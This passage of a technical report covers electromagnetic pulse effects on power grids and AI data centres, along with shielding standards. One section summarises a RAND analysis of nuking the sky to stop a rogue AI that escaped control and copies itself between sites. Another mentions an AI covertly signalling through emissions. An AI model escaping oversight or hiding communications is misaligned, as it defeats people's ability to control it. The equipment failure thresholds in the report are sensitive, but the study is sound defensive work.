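| E3 | about 1 second to several minutes | some hundredths of 1 V/m | transformers and the stability of the grid |

### Yield and height

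The yield of a weapon, its total explosive energy, has little effect on the peak of E1. Each fast electron goes on to free others, and one with an energy of 1 million electronvolts frees about 30,000. These slower electrons make the air conduct. The pulse's own field drives a current through that air, which opposes the current that produces the pulse. The field stops growing when the two balance:

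E ≈ J / σ

Here *J* is the current density of the fast electrons and σ is the conductivity of the air. Doubling the number of gamma rays roughly doubles both, so *E* hardly changes.

Standards writers agreed on 50,000 V/m as a worst case, and the fields from real weapons vary around it. Savage and colleagues say that the strongest fields from all known weapons differ by only about a factor of ten, and that a small weapon can produce a stronger E1 than a much larger one. How quickly the gamma rays arrive matters more than yield, because fast-arriving gamma rays build up the field before the air becomes conductive.

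The height of the explosion determines the area. The pulse reaches every place with a direct line of sight to the burst, an area of

A = 2πR² × h / (R + h)

where *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres, and *h* is the height. A burst at 75 kilometres exposes about 3 million square kilometres. One at 400 kilometres exposes 15 million, nearly twice the area of the contiguous United States, but with a weaker field because the gamma rays have spread out more. For a typical weapon, Savage and colleagues find the strongest field at a height of about 75 kilometres.

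Even then, the peak field averages only about 10% of its maximum over the exposed area. In the northern hemisphere, the field is strongest somewhat south of the point beneath the explosion. The field almost vanishes at a spot north of that point, because the gamma rays there travel along the Earth's magnetic field lines, so the electrons' paths hardly bend.

### Starfish Prime

In July 1962 the US exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. Hawaii was about 1,400 kilometres away, well within the line of sight. According to Savage and colleagues, burglar alarms and air-raid sirens went off there, some street lights went out while others came on, and fuses blew. A microwave telephone link failed, and the pulse damaged a radio transmitter that scientists were using for an experiment.

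Later analysts tried to explain why some of the street lights had failed. They estimated that the circuits, which normally carried 6.6 amperes, would fail at about 14, and calculated that the pulse had induced 140. Since only some of the lights failed, the calculated current either applied only to the worst-placed circuits or was too high.

The Soviet Union ran its own tests over land that year, and a Russian scientist described the effects in 1994. An overhead communication line failed, and so did a buried one more than 600 kilometres from the point beneath the explosion. Power lines fell after their insulators broke, and diesel generators stopped working. Savage and colleagues attribute the communication line failures partly to the later, slower parts of the pulse, and the rest to E1.

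These tests are the only direct experience of HEMP but a poor guide to its effects today. Hawaii's electronics used vacuum tubes and its power grid used mechanical relays, both of which withstand far stronger pulses than chips do. Hawaii also had no transmission lines hundreds of kilometres long, so E3 could induce little current there.

### Wide damage or narrow damage

The EMP Commission, a panel that the US Congress created to assess the threat, considered the power grid one of the most worrying targets. It stressed that a blackout could make its own repair harder, because repair crews need fuel and telephones, and both depend on electricity. Savage and colleagues at Metatech, a consulting company, did much of the technical work behind this view.

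They first calculated the voltage that E1 would induce in cables at random places and angles. A 100-metre control cable on the ground would typically pick up 380 volts from a burst at 170 kilometres and 780 volts from one at 75 kilometres. About 1% of such cables would pick up around 10,000 volts. A vertical cable only 4 metres long would typically pick up more, between 1,200 and 4,000 volts, because the ground cancels much of the horizontal field but not the vertical field.

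For the commission, they then injected 50-nanosecond pulses into working equipment, one socket at a time. Old mechanical relays survived 8,000 volts. A modern electronic relay needed a restart after 3,200 volts, but no pulse of this length damaged it. Of two industrial controllers, one was damaged at about 600 volts and the other at 3,300. A typical long cable picks up 380 to 780 volts, so the weaker controller would be at risk in many places and the electronic relay in few.

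Local power lines could pick up 200,000 to 400,000 volts, enough to start an arc across many insulators. In Russian tests with the power on, one of six insulators broke because the line's own current followed the path the pulse had opened. Distribution transformers failed at 264,000 to 304,000 volts, but those with lightning arresters survived up to 1 million volts. A burst 170 kilometres above Ohio would expose 83% of the highest-voltage substations in the United States to the pulse within one cycle of the grid's alternating current.

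This work is weakest where it extrapolates from damage to one controller to damage across a country. Metatech tested few examples of each device and calculated the cable voltages rather than measuring them. A real pulse would also strike every socket at once, which could make the failures worse. Savage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has been able to predict a complex system's failure level to within a factor of ten. They expect unprotected equipment on long cables to be "hard hit", but reject the popular idea that all electronics would stop.

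The main opposing evidence is a three-year study by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), supported by more than 60 US utilities. It used attack scenarios from Los Alamos National Laboratory (EPRI, 2019) and combined laboratory tests of transmission equipment with simulations of the grid. According to Transformer Technology's *EPRI report reveals existing tech would protect U.S. grid against electromagnetic pulses* (2019), surges on connecting cables could damage or disrupt electronics, but digital relays generally withstood direct exposure to E1, and the study found little damage to large transformers.

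EPRI also simulated the effects of E3 alone on the whole grid. It found that voltage could collapse across several states or more after bursts over some of the targets, but no scenario brought down the grid nationwide. Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report* reports that the research does not support predictions of a national blackout lasting months or years.

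Critics responded quickly. Resilient Societies' *EPRI Study Admits EMP Threat to US Electric Grid* (2019) argues that EPRI confirmed widespread relay failures but played down the blackouts that would follow. OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019) reports that the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force (EDTF) began its own review at a meeting of nearly 200 military, government, academic and industry experts. In that review, EDTF (2019) objects that EPRI modeled explosions in places where they would not produce the strongest fields, implied that only megaton weapons are dangerous, and underestimated how often relays would fail.

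The point about megaton weapons is right for E1, because its peak hardly depends on yield. The objection about relays has less support. The commission's own tests also failed to damage a modern relay with short pulses, although pulses a thousand times longer broke one of its sockets at about 600 volts.

A more serious limitation is the study's scope. In EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, EPRI expert Randy Horton says the work covered only the transmission system, whereas a HEMP "would hit everything". The study left out power stations, local lines, fuel pipelines and telephone networks, all of which affect how long a blackout lasts. *Testing Protective Relays and Power Generation Control Systems to HEMP* (Rooney, Bollen and colleagues, 2020) describes later US defence tests that included power-station controls.

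Both sides have an interest in the answer. Utilities helped to fund the EPRI study and would have to pay for protection, while several of the critics campaign for such protection. Radasky worked on both the 2010 report and the commission's tests, and later wrote *Blackout Warfare* (2021) with Peter Pry. One section of the book is headed "HEMP attack is easy".

The two sides agree more about hardware than about consequences. Both found that surges on cables are the main danger and that good relays are fairly robust. It is therefore reasonable to expect a blackout across several states. A national blackout lasting many months would require failures in parts of the system that neither side has tested thoroughly, so the evidence doesn't settle whether one could happen.

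### Damaged computers and lost power

A data centre could stop because E1 damaged its computers or because the grid failed. A windowless concrete building reduces E1 by about 10 dB, so a field of 50,000 V/m outside would be about 16,000 V/m inside, three times the level at which ultra-wideband pulses damaged computer-sized equipment. At the average for the exposed area, about 5,000 V/m outside, the field inside would be about 1,600 V/m, slightly too weak to upset such equipment.

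This estimate probably overstates the risk to servers. EPRI estimates that 99% of E1's energy is below about 100 MHz, where the wavelength is at least 3 metres. A server is much smaller than that, so E1 couples into it less efficiently than an ultra-wideband pulse does. The estimate understates the risk to anything with a long copper cable, such as the controls for power and cooling. Many data centres near the strongest field could therefore lose equipment. Most of those farther out would probably still have working servers but might lose some controllers.

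Losing the grid affects a much larger area, including places that the pulse never reached. A data centre can run on generators, but usually only for days without new fuel, and Savage and colleagues point out that petrol stations often shut down when the power fails. If the fuel ran out, the servers would stop undamaged and could restart when the power came back. Replacing thousands of damaged accelerators could take much longer than waiting for electricity.

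Vehicles and robots could also survive the pulse but lose their supply of fuel or electricity. Savage and colleagues doubt that more than a very small fraction of cars would stop, because their cables are short, but ask how long the rest could run if petrol supplies failed. An undamaged delivery robot would likewise still need somewhere to charge.

### HEMP as a weapon against a rogue AI

In a November 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer examines whether the US could use HEMP against a rogue AI, meaning one that operates outside human control in ways nobody intended. He considers only an extreme case, in which the AI has spread or will soon spread across the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He chose to examine HEMP, an internet shutdown and specialised AI tools because one country might be able to use each of them quickly and with global effect. He left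 out high-power microwaves because they would be difficult to use on that scale.

Vermeer argues that HEMP would work only if the computers failed, enough weapons were available, it harmed the AI more than humanity, and no nuclear power retaliated.

Vermeer considers it highly uncertain that computers would fail, and sees no practical way to find out without setting off a real pulse. Large computing facilities may also have better natural shielding than most buildings. His coverage target supports this doubt. At 75% of the peak, the field outside is 37,500 V/m, which a windowless building with metal siding would reduce to about 3,750 V/m. That is enough to upset computer-sized equipment but not to damage it, so many servers might crash and restart. Vermeer adds that the attack could still deprive the AI of electricity by disrupting the grid, but only after the generators ran out of fuel.

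The number of weapons needed depends on the field strength required. Vermeer estimates that a single explosion produces more than 75% of the peak field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions (division gives 80). Covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150, and covering all of it would take 1,500.

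Far fewer explosions would be needed if a much weaker field were enough. A burst at 75 kilometres exposes 3 million square kilometres to some field, so about 50 could reach all the land on Earth if their areas did not overlap. But the average peak would be only about 5,000 V/m, which most computers indoors would probably survive. The US has several thousand nuclear warheads, so the supply of warheads is a smaller obstacle than the need for suitable designs and enough missiles to deliver them. Each explosion also leaves the upper air ionised, and Vermeer says the attacker would have to wait an unknown time before the next one. An AI that was still running could use the delay to copy itself elsewhere.

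Perhaps the hardest question is whether the pulse would harm the AI more than humanity. Vermeer assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers, possibly with shielded robots and backup copies. People would lose much of the power, communications and computing they needed to fight it. An unplugged storage drive has no long cables to collect the pulse, so a copy of the AI kept on one could run again on any surviving machines with electricity. Meanwhile, people would die while hospitals and water systems were without power. An AI that depended on a few very large data centres would be much easier to cripple, but stopping it would not require a strike on the whole world.

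The risk of retaliation may be enough to rule out the plan. To other governments, nuclear missiles rising towards their territory would look like a first strike, and Vermeer warns that even partner nations might respond. Explaining the plan beforehand could reduce this danger, but it would take time and remove HEMP's main attraction, that one country could act quickly and alone. An AI with access to government communications might also learn of the plan.

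All four conditions must hold at once. If they were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all four would be about 6%. Vermeer gives no probabilities, but he considers it extremely unlikely that all four could be met, especially for a global attack, and concludes that HEMP may not be a viable option. He argues that cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would do less harm where the AI's location is known. He also concludes that no existing technical measure is likely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread, so preventing the spread matters most.

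This reasoning seems sound, although he roughly estimated the number of explosions from a diagram for one typical weapon. He was partly trying to test ideas that others had proposed too casually. He told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". The Vox article describes the same difficulty from the AI's side: current models already run across several data centres, and a rogue one would quickly copy itself to others.

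### Chips designed to fail

Users of online forums have suggested making AI chips more susceptible to electromagnetic pulses, so that a weaker pulse could disable them. This might reduce the number of explosions needed, but it would not help with retaliation or with the damage to everything else. It would also not change the chips already in use.

The circuit board or power supply would have to be the weak part, since long conductors collect far more energy than the chip itself. An owner who wanted to keep the machine running could put it in a metal enclosure, as could a rogue AI with robots. Shielding of 40 dB would reduce a field of 50,000 V/m to 500 V/m.

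Every honest owner's computers would also be easier to damage. The briefcase-sized source described earlier produces 5,000 V/m at 45 metres. If servers suffered damage at 1,000 V/m, the same source could damage them from 225 metres, which is outside the fence at many sites. Governments that can require chipmakers to build in a weakness could instead require a secure way to switch the chips off. This would not need a nuclear explosion and would be harder for a criminal with a portable source to exploit.

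## Shielding, filtering and other protection

A shielded enclosure needs openings for air, power, data, coolant and people, and these are harder to build well than the metal walls. One untreated opening can let in more energy than all the metal around it.

### Nested zones

Engineers usually divide the protection among nested zones: the site, the building, a room, a rack and the device itself. The 1 GW beam from the range formula produces a peak of about 2,450 V/m at 100 metres. Reducing that to 3 V/m, which ordinary IT equipment has to withstand in tests, requires 58 dB of attenuation. The table shows one way to divide this attenuation among the zones, using the middle values from the margin calculation for the building and the rack.

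| Zone | Measure | Reduction | Field that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | fence at 300 m instead of 100 m | 9.5 dB | 820 V/m |
| Building | ordinary walls | 15 dB | 145 V/m |
| Room | metal lining | 30 dB | 4.6 V/m |
| Rack | metal cabinet | 5 dB | 2.6 V/m |

The device's own immunity counts toward the total protection. A server known to withstand 300 V/m would need only 18 dB of attenuation from the other zones, so its owner could leave out the shielded room. The attenuation of successive zones adds up only if the builder also protects every cable where it crosses a boundary, because an unprotected cable carries energy past several zones at once.

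Some equipment needs a more heavily shielded zone than the rest. The National Coordinating Center for Communications gives the example of a building with 30 dB of shielding for less sensitive equipment and an inner barrier that adds another 50 dB for more sensitive equipment. WBDG, an online guide to the design of US government buildings, suggests combining a reinforced concrete structure with foil or conductive paint on the inner walls and shielded cases for particular machines.

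An owner can also shield each machine separately, which works well if only a few are critical, such as the cooling controllers. Where operators often replace equipment, the National Coordinating Center for Communications prefers a single barrier around everything, because it is easier to test and the machines inside need no special protection. A single barrier therefore suits an AI data centre, which may replace its servers every few years.

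### How metal stops a field

A metal wall weakens a wave by reflection and absorption. The incoming field drives currents in the surface of the metal, and these currents radiate a wave that almost cancels the field there and travels back towards the source. The small remainder enters the metal, where it drives further currents, turns into heat and dies away. In decibels, the two losses are approximately

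reflection = 20·log(377 / 4Z)

absorption = 8.7 × t / δ

where Z is the surface impedance of the metal in ohms, *t* is its thickness, and δ is the depth over which the field falls by 63%. For aluminium at 1 GHz, Z is about 0.015 ohms and δ is 2.6 micrometres. Reflection alone gives about 76 dB. Kitchen foil 16 micrometres thick absorbs another 53 dB, so a sealed box of foil would in theory provide about 130 dB.

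Shielded rooms have steel walls, typically 3 to 6 millimetres thick. Steel is strong and easy to weld, and it works better than copper or aluminium at low frequencies. Reflection does little against a slowly changing magnetic field, so the metal has to absorb it. Steel's high magnetic permeability reduces the skin depth δ, so a wall of a given thickness absorbs more of the field.

Real rooms fall far short of 130 dB because of their points of entry, the openings, cables and pipes through which energy can get through the shield. If the walls let through a millionth of the field (120 dB) and a vent lets through a hundredth (40 dB), the room has about 40 dB of shielding, and doubling the thickness of the walls would make no measurable difference.

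The best-known standard for such rooms therefore limits the number of entries. The 1998 edition of MIL-STD-188-125-1, the US Department of Defense's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based C4I Facilities*, sets design goals of fewer than 20 pipes, fewer than 10 vents and at most two feeders from the public grid. Long cables and pipes should enter at one place, as far as possible from the doors and vents, so that the currents they bring do not leak in through a nearby seam.

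### Air vents

A honeycomb of narrow metal tubes lets air through but blocks radio waves. A wave can travel along a tube only if at least half a wavelength fits across it. The metal walls short-circuit the field of a longer wave, which then dies away within a few tube widths. Engineers call such a tube a waveguide below cutoff. The National Coordinating Center for Communications estimates the cutoff frequency of an air-filled tube as

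f_c = 150,000,000 / d

in hertz, where *d* is the greatest width in metres. Below cutoff, the attenuation in decibels of a tube of length *L* is roughly

A = 27.3 × (L / d) × √(1 − (f / f_c)²)

A cell 5 millimetres wide has a cutoff frequency of 30 GHz. If it is 25 millimetres deep, it attenuates signals by about 136 dB at low frequencies and 129 dB at 10 GHz.

Each cell in a vent leaks a little. In the worst case, the leaks from *N* cells arrive in step and their fields add, so engineers deduct 20·log *N* from the attenuation of a single cell. A panel 30 centimetres square has about 3,600 cells, so the deduction is 71 dB, which leaves 58 dB at 10 GHz. If the leaks arrived out of step, only their powers would add and the deduction would be 36 dB, but a designer can't count on that. Making the cells only 5 millimetres deeper raises the worst case to 83 dB.

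The right cell size depends on the threat. According to the National Coordinating Center for Communications, openings 10 centimetres wide are narrow enough for the nuclear pulse, but protection against IEMI requires openings of about 1 centimetre. The cutoff formula gives a 10-centimetre tube a cutoff frequency of 1.5 GHz, so a 3 GHz microwave beam passes through it freely, while a 1-centimetre tube blocks everything up to 15 GHz. Narrow cells also restrict airflow, so the panel has to be larger.

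Nobody may run a wire through a honeycomb cell, because a tube with a conductor along its middle has no cutoff at all.

### Power lines

A power cable has to conduct, so no waveguide can protect it. Two devices share the job because each fails where the other works.

A surge protective device limits voltage. The usual type for power lines is a metal oxide varistor, which hardly conducts at normal voltages but conducts strongly above a threshold, diverting the surge to ground. Disturbances below the threshold are not diverted, so a 50-volt radio signal on a 120-volt line can pass through, and 50 volts is more than enough to upset a circuit. The device may also respond too slowly. The National Coordinating Center for Communications gives rise times of about 1 microsecond for a lightning surge, 10 nanoseconds for E1 on a cable and 1 nanosecond for conducted IEMI, and warns that a fast pulse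 can briefly reach three times the device's rated voltage.

A low-pass filter on a power line uses coils and capacitors to pass the 50 or 60 hertz supply and block much higher frequencies, however weak the signal. A large surge can break down the capacitors or saturate the coils, which stops the filter from working. A surge-protection device therefore goes before the filter and reduces the surge to a level the filter can withstand. The filter then removes the short spike that gets past the device, along with any weak interference.

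The Department of Defense specifies how well protective devices on wires entering a shield must perform. To test them, engineers inject a pulse of 2,500 amperes into each wire outside the shield. The pulse rises within 20 nanoseconds and lasts about half a microsecond. No more than 10 amperes may get through to the inside, a 250-fold reduction, or 48 dB. The devices must also survive two weaker but much longer pulses, which imitate the later parts of a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP).

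For less critical sites, the National Coordinating Center for Communications gives a calculation for protecting equipment without the filter. A 120-volt line gets a protective device rated at twice the line voltage, or 240 volts. A spike of three times that rating would be 720 volts, below the 1,000 volts that ordinary equipment withstands at its power socket in fast-pulse tests. The argument is weaker for data centres that feed their racks at 240 volts, because the same calculation gives 1,440 volts, which is above that test level.

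US federal guides differ on whether a battery supply can replace a surge protector. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Resilient Power Best Practices for Critical Facilities and Sites* (2022) accepts a good battery supply as a substitute, particularly the type that constantly converts incoming power to direct current and back. The National Coordinating Center for Communications recommends the same type but says it needs protection from surges on the incoming line. Adding that protection is safer for a data centre, where losing the battery supply could stop all the equipment it powers.

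CISA estimates that a buried cable picks up 10 to 20 dB less of the E1 pulse than one in the open, and the Department of Defense requires the last 16 metres of a grid feeder to run underground. Clip-on rings of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, provide only 1 or 2 dB of attenuation each, but several in a row can provide about 10 dB on a cable that an owner can't otherwise protect.

### Data cables, pipes and doors

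Optical fibre can carry data through a shield without conducting interference, because glass does not conduct. The fibre enters through a narrow metal tube, which acts as a waveguide below cutoff. The cable must contain no metal, although manufacturers often add some for strength or to carry power. The Department of Defense requires all standard data lines to enter as fibre, and requires builders to fill or cap the tube so that nobody later pushes a copper wire through the spare space.

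Fibre moves the weak point to the converter that turns electrical signals into light. A strong pulse will probably destroy a converter outside the shield, such as one connected to a rooftop antenna that receives satellite time signals. The owner can protect the converter, or accept its loss and keep a second clock inside the shield.

A metal coolant pipe can let energy through a shield along its wall and through its bore. To limit the current entering along the wall, the pipe is bonded to the shield, meaning the two are joined so that current flows freely between them. A weld around the pipe's whole circumference lets the current spread over the outside of the shield. If only a single wire connects them, much of a fast pulse continues along the pipe into the room and radiates from it. The bore needs the same treatment as an air vent. Plastic pipes and rubber hoses have to change to metal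 before they reach the shield, because waves would pass through the hole around them.

Because a door can't be welded shut, its frame has a gasket, usually a row of springy metal fingers that press against the door. The fingers divide the long slot between door and frame into many tiny ones, which leak far less.

An open door gives no protection, so the strictest designs have two doors with a metal-lined lobby between them and an interlock that keeps one closed. Some military sites use a long metal corridor as a waveguide, which weakens only waves below its cutoff frequency. A corridor 2.1 metres high has a cutoff of about 70 MHz, so it helps against much of E1, but stopping microwaves requires a closed door.

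### Liquid-cooled AI racks

Liquid cooling removes much of the need for air vents. Cooling the 120-kilowatt rack from the cooling example with air that warms by 15 °C would take 6.6 cubic metres of air a second, which at 3 metres a second requires 2.2 square metres of honeycomb. With 5-millimetre cells, that honeycomb would have 88,000 openings and a deduction of 99 dB. Water warming by the same amount would need to flow at only 1.9 litres a second, which at 2 metres a second fits through a pipe 3.5 centimetres wide. Most liquid-cooled racks still remove some heat by air, so they still need vents, though smaller ones.

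Radio waves are about nine times shorter in water than in air, so filling a pipe with water lowers its cutoff frequency by the same factor. The 3.5-centimetre pipe has a cutoff frequency of 4.3 GHz when empty but only about 480 MHz when full, so it would meet the military requirement of at least 1.5 GHz in a dry test but not in use. Water also absorbs radio waves, strongly above about 1 GHz, so the worst leakage is likely to be at a few hundred megahertz. Splitting the flow among ten tubes, each 1.1 centimetres wide, would meet the requirement with water in them but would take more pumping power. The simplest precaution is to test the shield with coolant in the pipes.

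Power lines are harder to filter when they supply a large load. Each megawatt at 415 volts requires about 1,400 amperes in each of the three phases, and the filters have to carry that current continuously without overheating. Filtering where the supply enters at a higher voltage reduces the current, but the filters then have to withstand that higher voltage.

Shielding is easier around a whole rack or row, because most links between racks are fibre and few copper data lines have to cross the shield. But a shielded room makes maintenance easier. Hardware fails every day in large clusters, and if technicians had to open a shielded cabinet for every repair, they would wear out its gaskets and might leave a door ajar. In a shielded room, they can swap servers without touching the shield.

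### Standards and protection levels

MIL-STD-188-125-1 sets performance requirements for fixed military facilities that must operate without interruption. The 1998 edition generally requires 80 dB of shielding up to 1 GHz, limits on current in cables, and a programme of tests. A newer edition, MIL-STD-188-125-1A, followed in March 2021. GlobalSpec's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based Facilities* (2021), a catalogue entry, lists it as active but under controlled distribution, so the publicly available figures are still those of the 1998 edition. The entry also states that the standard does not prescribe particular designs.

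Because of its frequency limit, this standard may not protect against microwaves. It allows vents with a cutoff frequency as low as 1.5 GHz, so a room could pass every test and still let in a 3 GHz beam through its vents.

The standards of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are meant for civilian use. Standard 61000-4-36 (IEC, 2020) gives methods for choosing the levels at which to test equipment against IEMI. This second edition replaced one from 2014, and the changes IEC lists include a new radiated test with hyperband and mesoband pulses. A laboratory could use this test to measure the immunity of an AI server. Specification 61000-5-10 (IEC, 2017) gives guidance on protecting new and existing commercial facilities from HEMP and IEMI. It applies once the customer has already decided that such protection is important.

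Standard 61000-5-6 (IEC, 2024) replaced a 2002 report on protecting installations from outside disturbances, including lightning and IEMI. Standard 61000-2-9 (IEC, 2025) updated the description of the HEMP field that designers use to decide what a building should withstand.

The National Coordinating Center for Communications combines the civilian and military standards into four protection levels, based on how long an organisation can tolerate an outage. Each level adds to the one before.

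| Level | Acceptable outage | Main measures | Shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | days | unplug spare equipment, wrap it in foil, fit lightning surge devices, store a week's fuel | none required |
| 2 | hours | surge devices rated for EMP, fibre, better battery supplies | none required |
| 3 | minutes | shielded racks, rooms or buildings to IEC standards, 30 days' fuel | at least 30 dB up to 10 GHz |
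| 4 | seconds | military standard, double doors, double surge protection | at least 80 dB up to 10 GHz |

The guidance recommends unplugging the power cord from the computer rather than only from the wall, because a cord left attached to the computer acts as an antenna.

Level 3 shielding, at 30 dB, reduces Radasky and Savage's planning figure of 10,000 V/m outside a building to about 320 V/m inside. An ultra-wideband pulse of that strength would probably do nothing, but a narrowband field might upset an ordinary computer. Level 4 shielding, at 80 dB, reduces the field to 1 V/m. This is weaker than the fields used in routine equipment tests, so the Department of Defense sets no special requirements for the electronics inside its shield. An AI data centre that can tolerate a restart has no technical need for 80 dB around its servers.

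The two federal guides differ on Level 3. CISA, which uses its own four levels of resilience, considers shielded rooms too expensive for most sites below the top level and puts more emphasis on cables. But at its third level, it recommends shielding critical electronics if the site has only a small secure perimeter.

### TEMPEST rooms

Some data centres may already have TEMPEST rooms, which are shielded to keep in faint emissions from secret work. A metal wall attenuates a wave equally in both directions, so a room that cuts an outgoing signal by 60 dB at 1 GHz will cut an incoming beam at that frequency by the same amount. The National Coordinating Center for Communications notes that ventilation panels commonly work up to 18 GHz, which satisfies the requirements for TEMPEST, HEMP and IEMI. In this respect, a TEMPEST room may protect better against microwaves than one built only to the 1998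 HEMP standard.

The filters are the doubtful part, because a TEMPEST filter is designed to stop tiny signals from leaving along the power line and may not survive thousands of amperes coming in. Luzetsky (2025), in *EMP Hardening of Critical Infrastructure*, explains that ordinary commercial interference filters can't handle the power and speed of E1. The same should apply to a TEMPEST filter unless it has been tested with large pulses. If the filter burns out as an open circuit, the room loses power. If its capacitors fail in another way, the power may stay on while the next pulse gets through.

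Przesmycki and Wnuk successfully tested two TEMPEST computers against a radiated field but not against a surge on the power line, so their results do not show whether TEMPEST filters can withstand one. The owner of a TEMPEST room should therefore ask for the filters' pulse ratings and, if the filters have none, fit surge protectors in front of them.

### Distance, detectors and spares

Distance protects everything on a site, including equipment that has to stay outdoors, such as cooling towers. CISA recommends a small secure perimeter at its second level and a large one at its fourth. A fence does not stop a drone carrying a source, though small drones can't lift the heaviest sources. At the fourth level, CISA also recommends surveying the terrain to find the most likely approach routes. The survey can guide cheap changes, such as moving cooling controllers away from a wall that faces a public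 road.

Field detectors can shorten an attack, although they don't weaken it. CISA points out that if an attack causes no damage, defenders may have time to detect it, find the source and stop it. A detector on each side of a building would show which side faces the strongest field. The detectors must respond within nanoseconds to register an ultra-wideband pulse, and they should report by wire or fibre, because an attack could block a radio link.

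A mobile phone or walkie-talkie very close to a detector can cause a false alarm, because it can produce about 100 V/m, as much as the threshold for HPEM. Detectors should therefore be placed where people don't carry phones past them, and an alarm should require readings from more than one detector.

A log of electromagnetic field readings is most useful if the detectors and servers share a clock. Engineers can then check whether a group of crashes began within the same second as a burst of radio energy. They can also tell which results to recompute, because a field that crashed some servers might have silently corrupted data on others. If the log shows no unusual field, they can rule out a radiated attack, but not a pulse injected into a cable.

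Spare parts limit the harm when protection fails. CISA says that storing spares can cost much less than hardening equipment. Spares make most sense for small parts whose failure can stop a whole data hall, such as pump controllers and network switches. WBDG says the spares must be at least as well protected as the parts they replace. Small electronics can be stored in a bag wrapped in two layers of heavy foil with overlapping seams. An ordinary metal dustbin lets radio-frequency energy in around its lid.

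### Restarting and moving elsewhere

A restart procedure can limit the effect of an upset to a short delay. CISA recommends setting equipment to start up in a usable state after a reset. In a data centre, pumps and their controllers should be running before the servers draw full power, because a liquid-cooled rack can overheat within minutes. Staff need a way to start the pumps by hand if the building management system has crashed.

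The National Coordinating Center for Communications advises against permanently connecting a generator to the grid through an automatic switch unless the connection has excellent surge protection, because the incoming line could carry a pulse into the generator's electronics. A data centre can hardly do without automatic switching to generator power, so it needs this protection. CISA recommends having a second way to switch over that can't fail for the same reason, and staying on generator power until engineers know why the main switch failed. Limited tests have shown that E1 can damage the controls of some generators. Portable diesel generators were unharmed in some tests, but those tests left out the cables, which are the main danger.

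A backup site can take over if an attack gets past the shielding. It can be in the same city if the threat is a microwave source, provided that the two sites share no power or network equipment. HEMP requires much more distance, because one burst at an altitude of 75 kilometres could expose two sites almost 2,000 kilometres apart. A burst at 400 kilometres could expose sites about 4,400 kilometres apart, although the field would be weaker. A second site on another continent avoids most of this risk if it holds current copies of the models and data and has enough free capacity to run the models.

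### How shields decay

Servers run normally whether the room around them has 80 dB of shielding or 20 dB, so a shield can fail without anyone noticing. The Department of Defense gives this as a reason to test shielding throughout a building's life.

In a shielded room, the doors usually degrade most because people use them every day. Their metal contact fingers bend or break, and dirt or paint insulates the fingers from the frame. Corrosion also insulates the joined surfaces at bolted seams, especially where two different metals meet in damp air. Even a new welded wall can have pinholes.

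Alterations to a shielded room can do more harm than wear. A single copper cable run through a newly drilled hole can carry energy straight into a room that had passed its tests. AI data centres often change their cabling and cooling, so they have many chances to make this mistake. The Department of Defense requires labels on the parts that matter for protection, a review of every planned change, and a new test wherever somebody has opened and repaired the shield.

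Surge devices wear out as they absorb surges. The gas discharge tubes that protect antenna cables can fail unnoticed, because the radio signal still passes normally when a tube no longer conducts surges. The National Coordinating Center for Communications recommends replacing them every few years and after severe thunderstorms nearby. Other surge devices should have a warning light or alarm. Without one, they may need replacement every year or two.

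In a full test, engineers place a transmitter on one side of the shield and a receiver on the other, then compare the reading with one taken without the shield. They also inject pulses into each cable and measure what arrives inside. Between full tests, a permanent transmitter outside and a receiver inside can reveal a new leak. At Level 3, the guidance allows the cheaper method that Liao and colleagues used at the power station, which uses existing radio signals. Operators worried about microwaves should add a test at several gigahertz with the doors closed, the fans running and the coolant in the pipes.

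## How much protection AI facilities should have

Rules for AI data centres rarely cover electromagnetic attack. Those that deal with electromagnetic fields are usually meant to stop computers from leaking information through them. Whether governments should require more protection depends on how likely an attack is, which nobody knows, and on what protection costs, which advocates of tougher rules seldom state.

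### What present rules ask for

The most demanding document is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a voluntary draft that sets out what AI companies would have to build to reach Security Level 5 (SL5) by 2028 or 2029. SL5 is meant to withstand the most capable foreign intelligence services. Every computer with access to protected models would sit in a shielded room with TEMPEST measures. Computers that handle the weights of the most valuable models would also need racks with 100 dB of shielding from 1 kilohertz to 10 GHz. The draft calls for these racks because spies can extract secrets from a computer's emissions, and because an advanced AI might modulate those emissions to communicate covertly.

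The SL5 draft contains no requirement about strong fields or pulses, even though its aims include keeping models available and its threat model includes states that want to stop a rival's project. The shielded racks would still help, since 100 dB of shielding cuts a field of 10,000 V/m to 0.1 V/m. But they would protect only the computers inside them, and the draft sets no pulse rating for the equipment on the power lines. It also leaves open whether the racks need the full 100 dB and how to separate the power and cooling of different shielded areas.

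Thiergart and colleagues built their SL5 draft on a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The draft uses a stricter version of PE-19, the catalogue's control against leakage, but omits PE-21, the control against electromagnetic pulses. PE-21 is a single sentence, and each organisation decides what to protect and how. FedRAMP's *Physical and Environmental Protection (PE)* reproduces both controls but assigns neither to a baseline, the set of controls that a cloud service needs for federal approval. Tarleton State University's *PE-21* also marks pulse protection as discretionary, but says it may be especially important for critical infrastructure.

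NIST is also writing guidance for AI data centres. Its draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), published for comment in July, covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling to a separate effort. Some of its advice would still limit the harm from an upset. For example, it describes software that recomputes only the lost part of a training step instead of returning to a checkpoint.

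*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares widely used security standards with the needs of AI training. It concludes that the standards were not written with AI training in mind and that, outside classified sites, they rarely require enough control of emissions. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) offers twelve general principles, such as involving security staff before the owner buys land.

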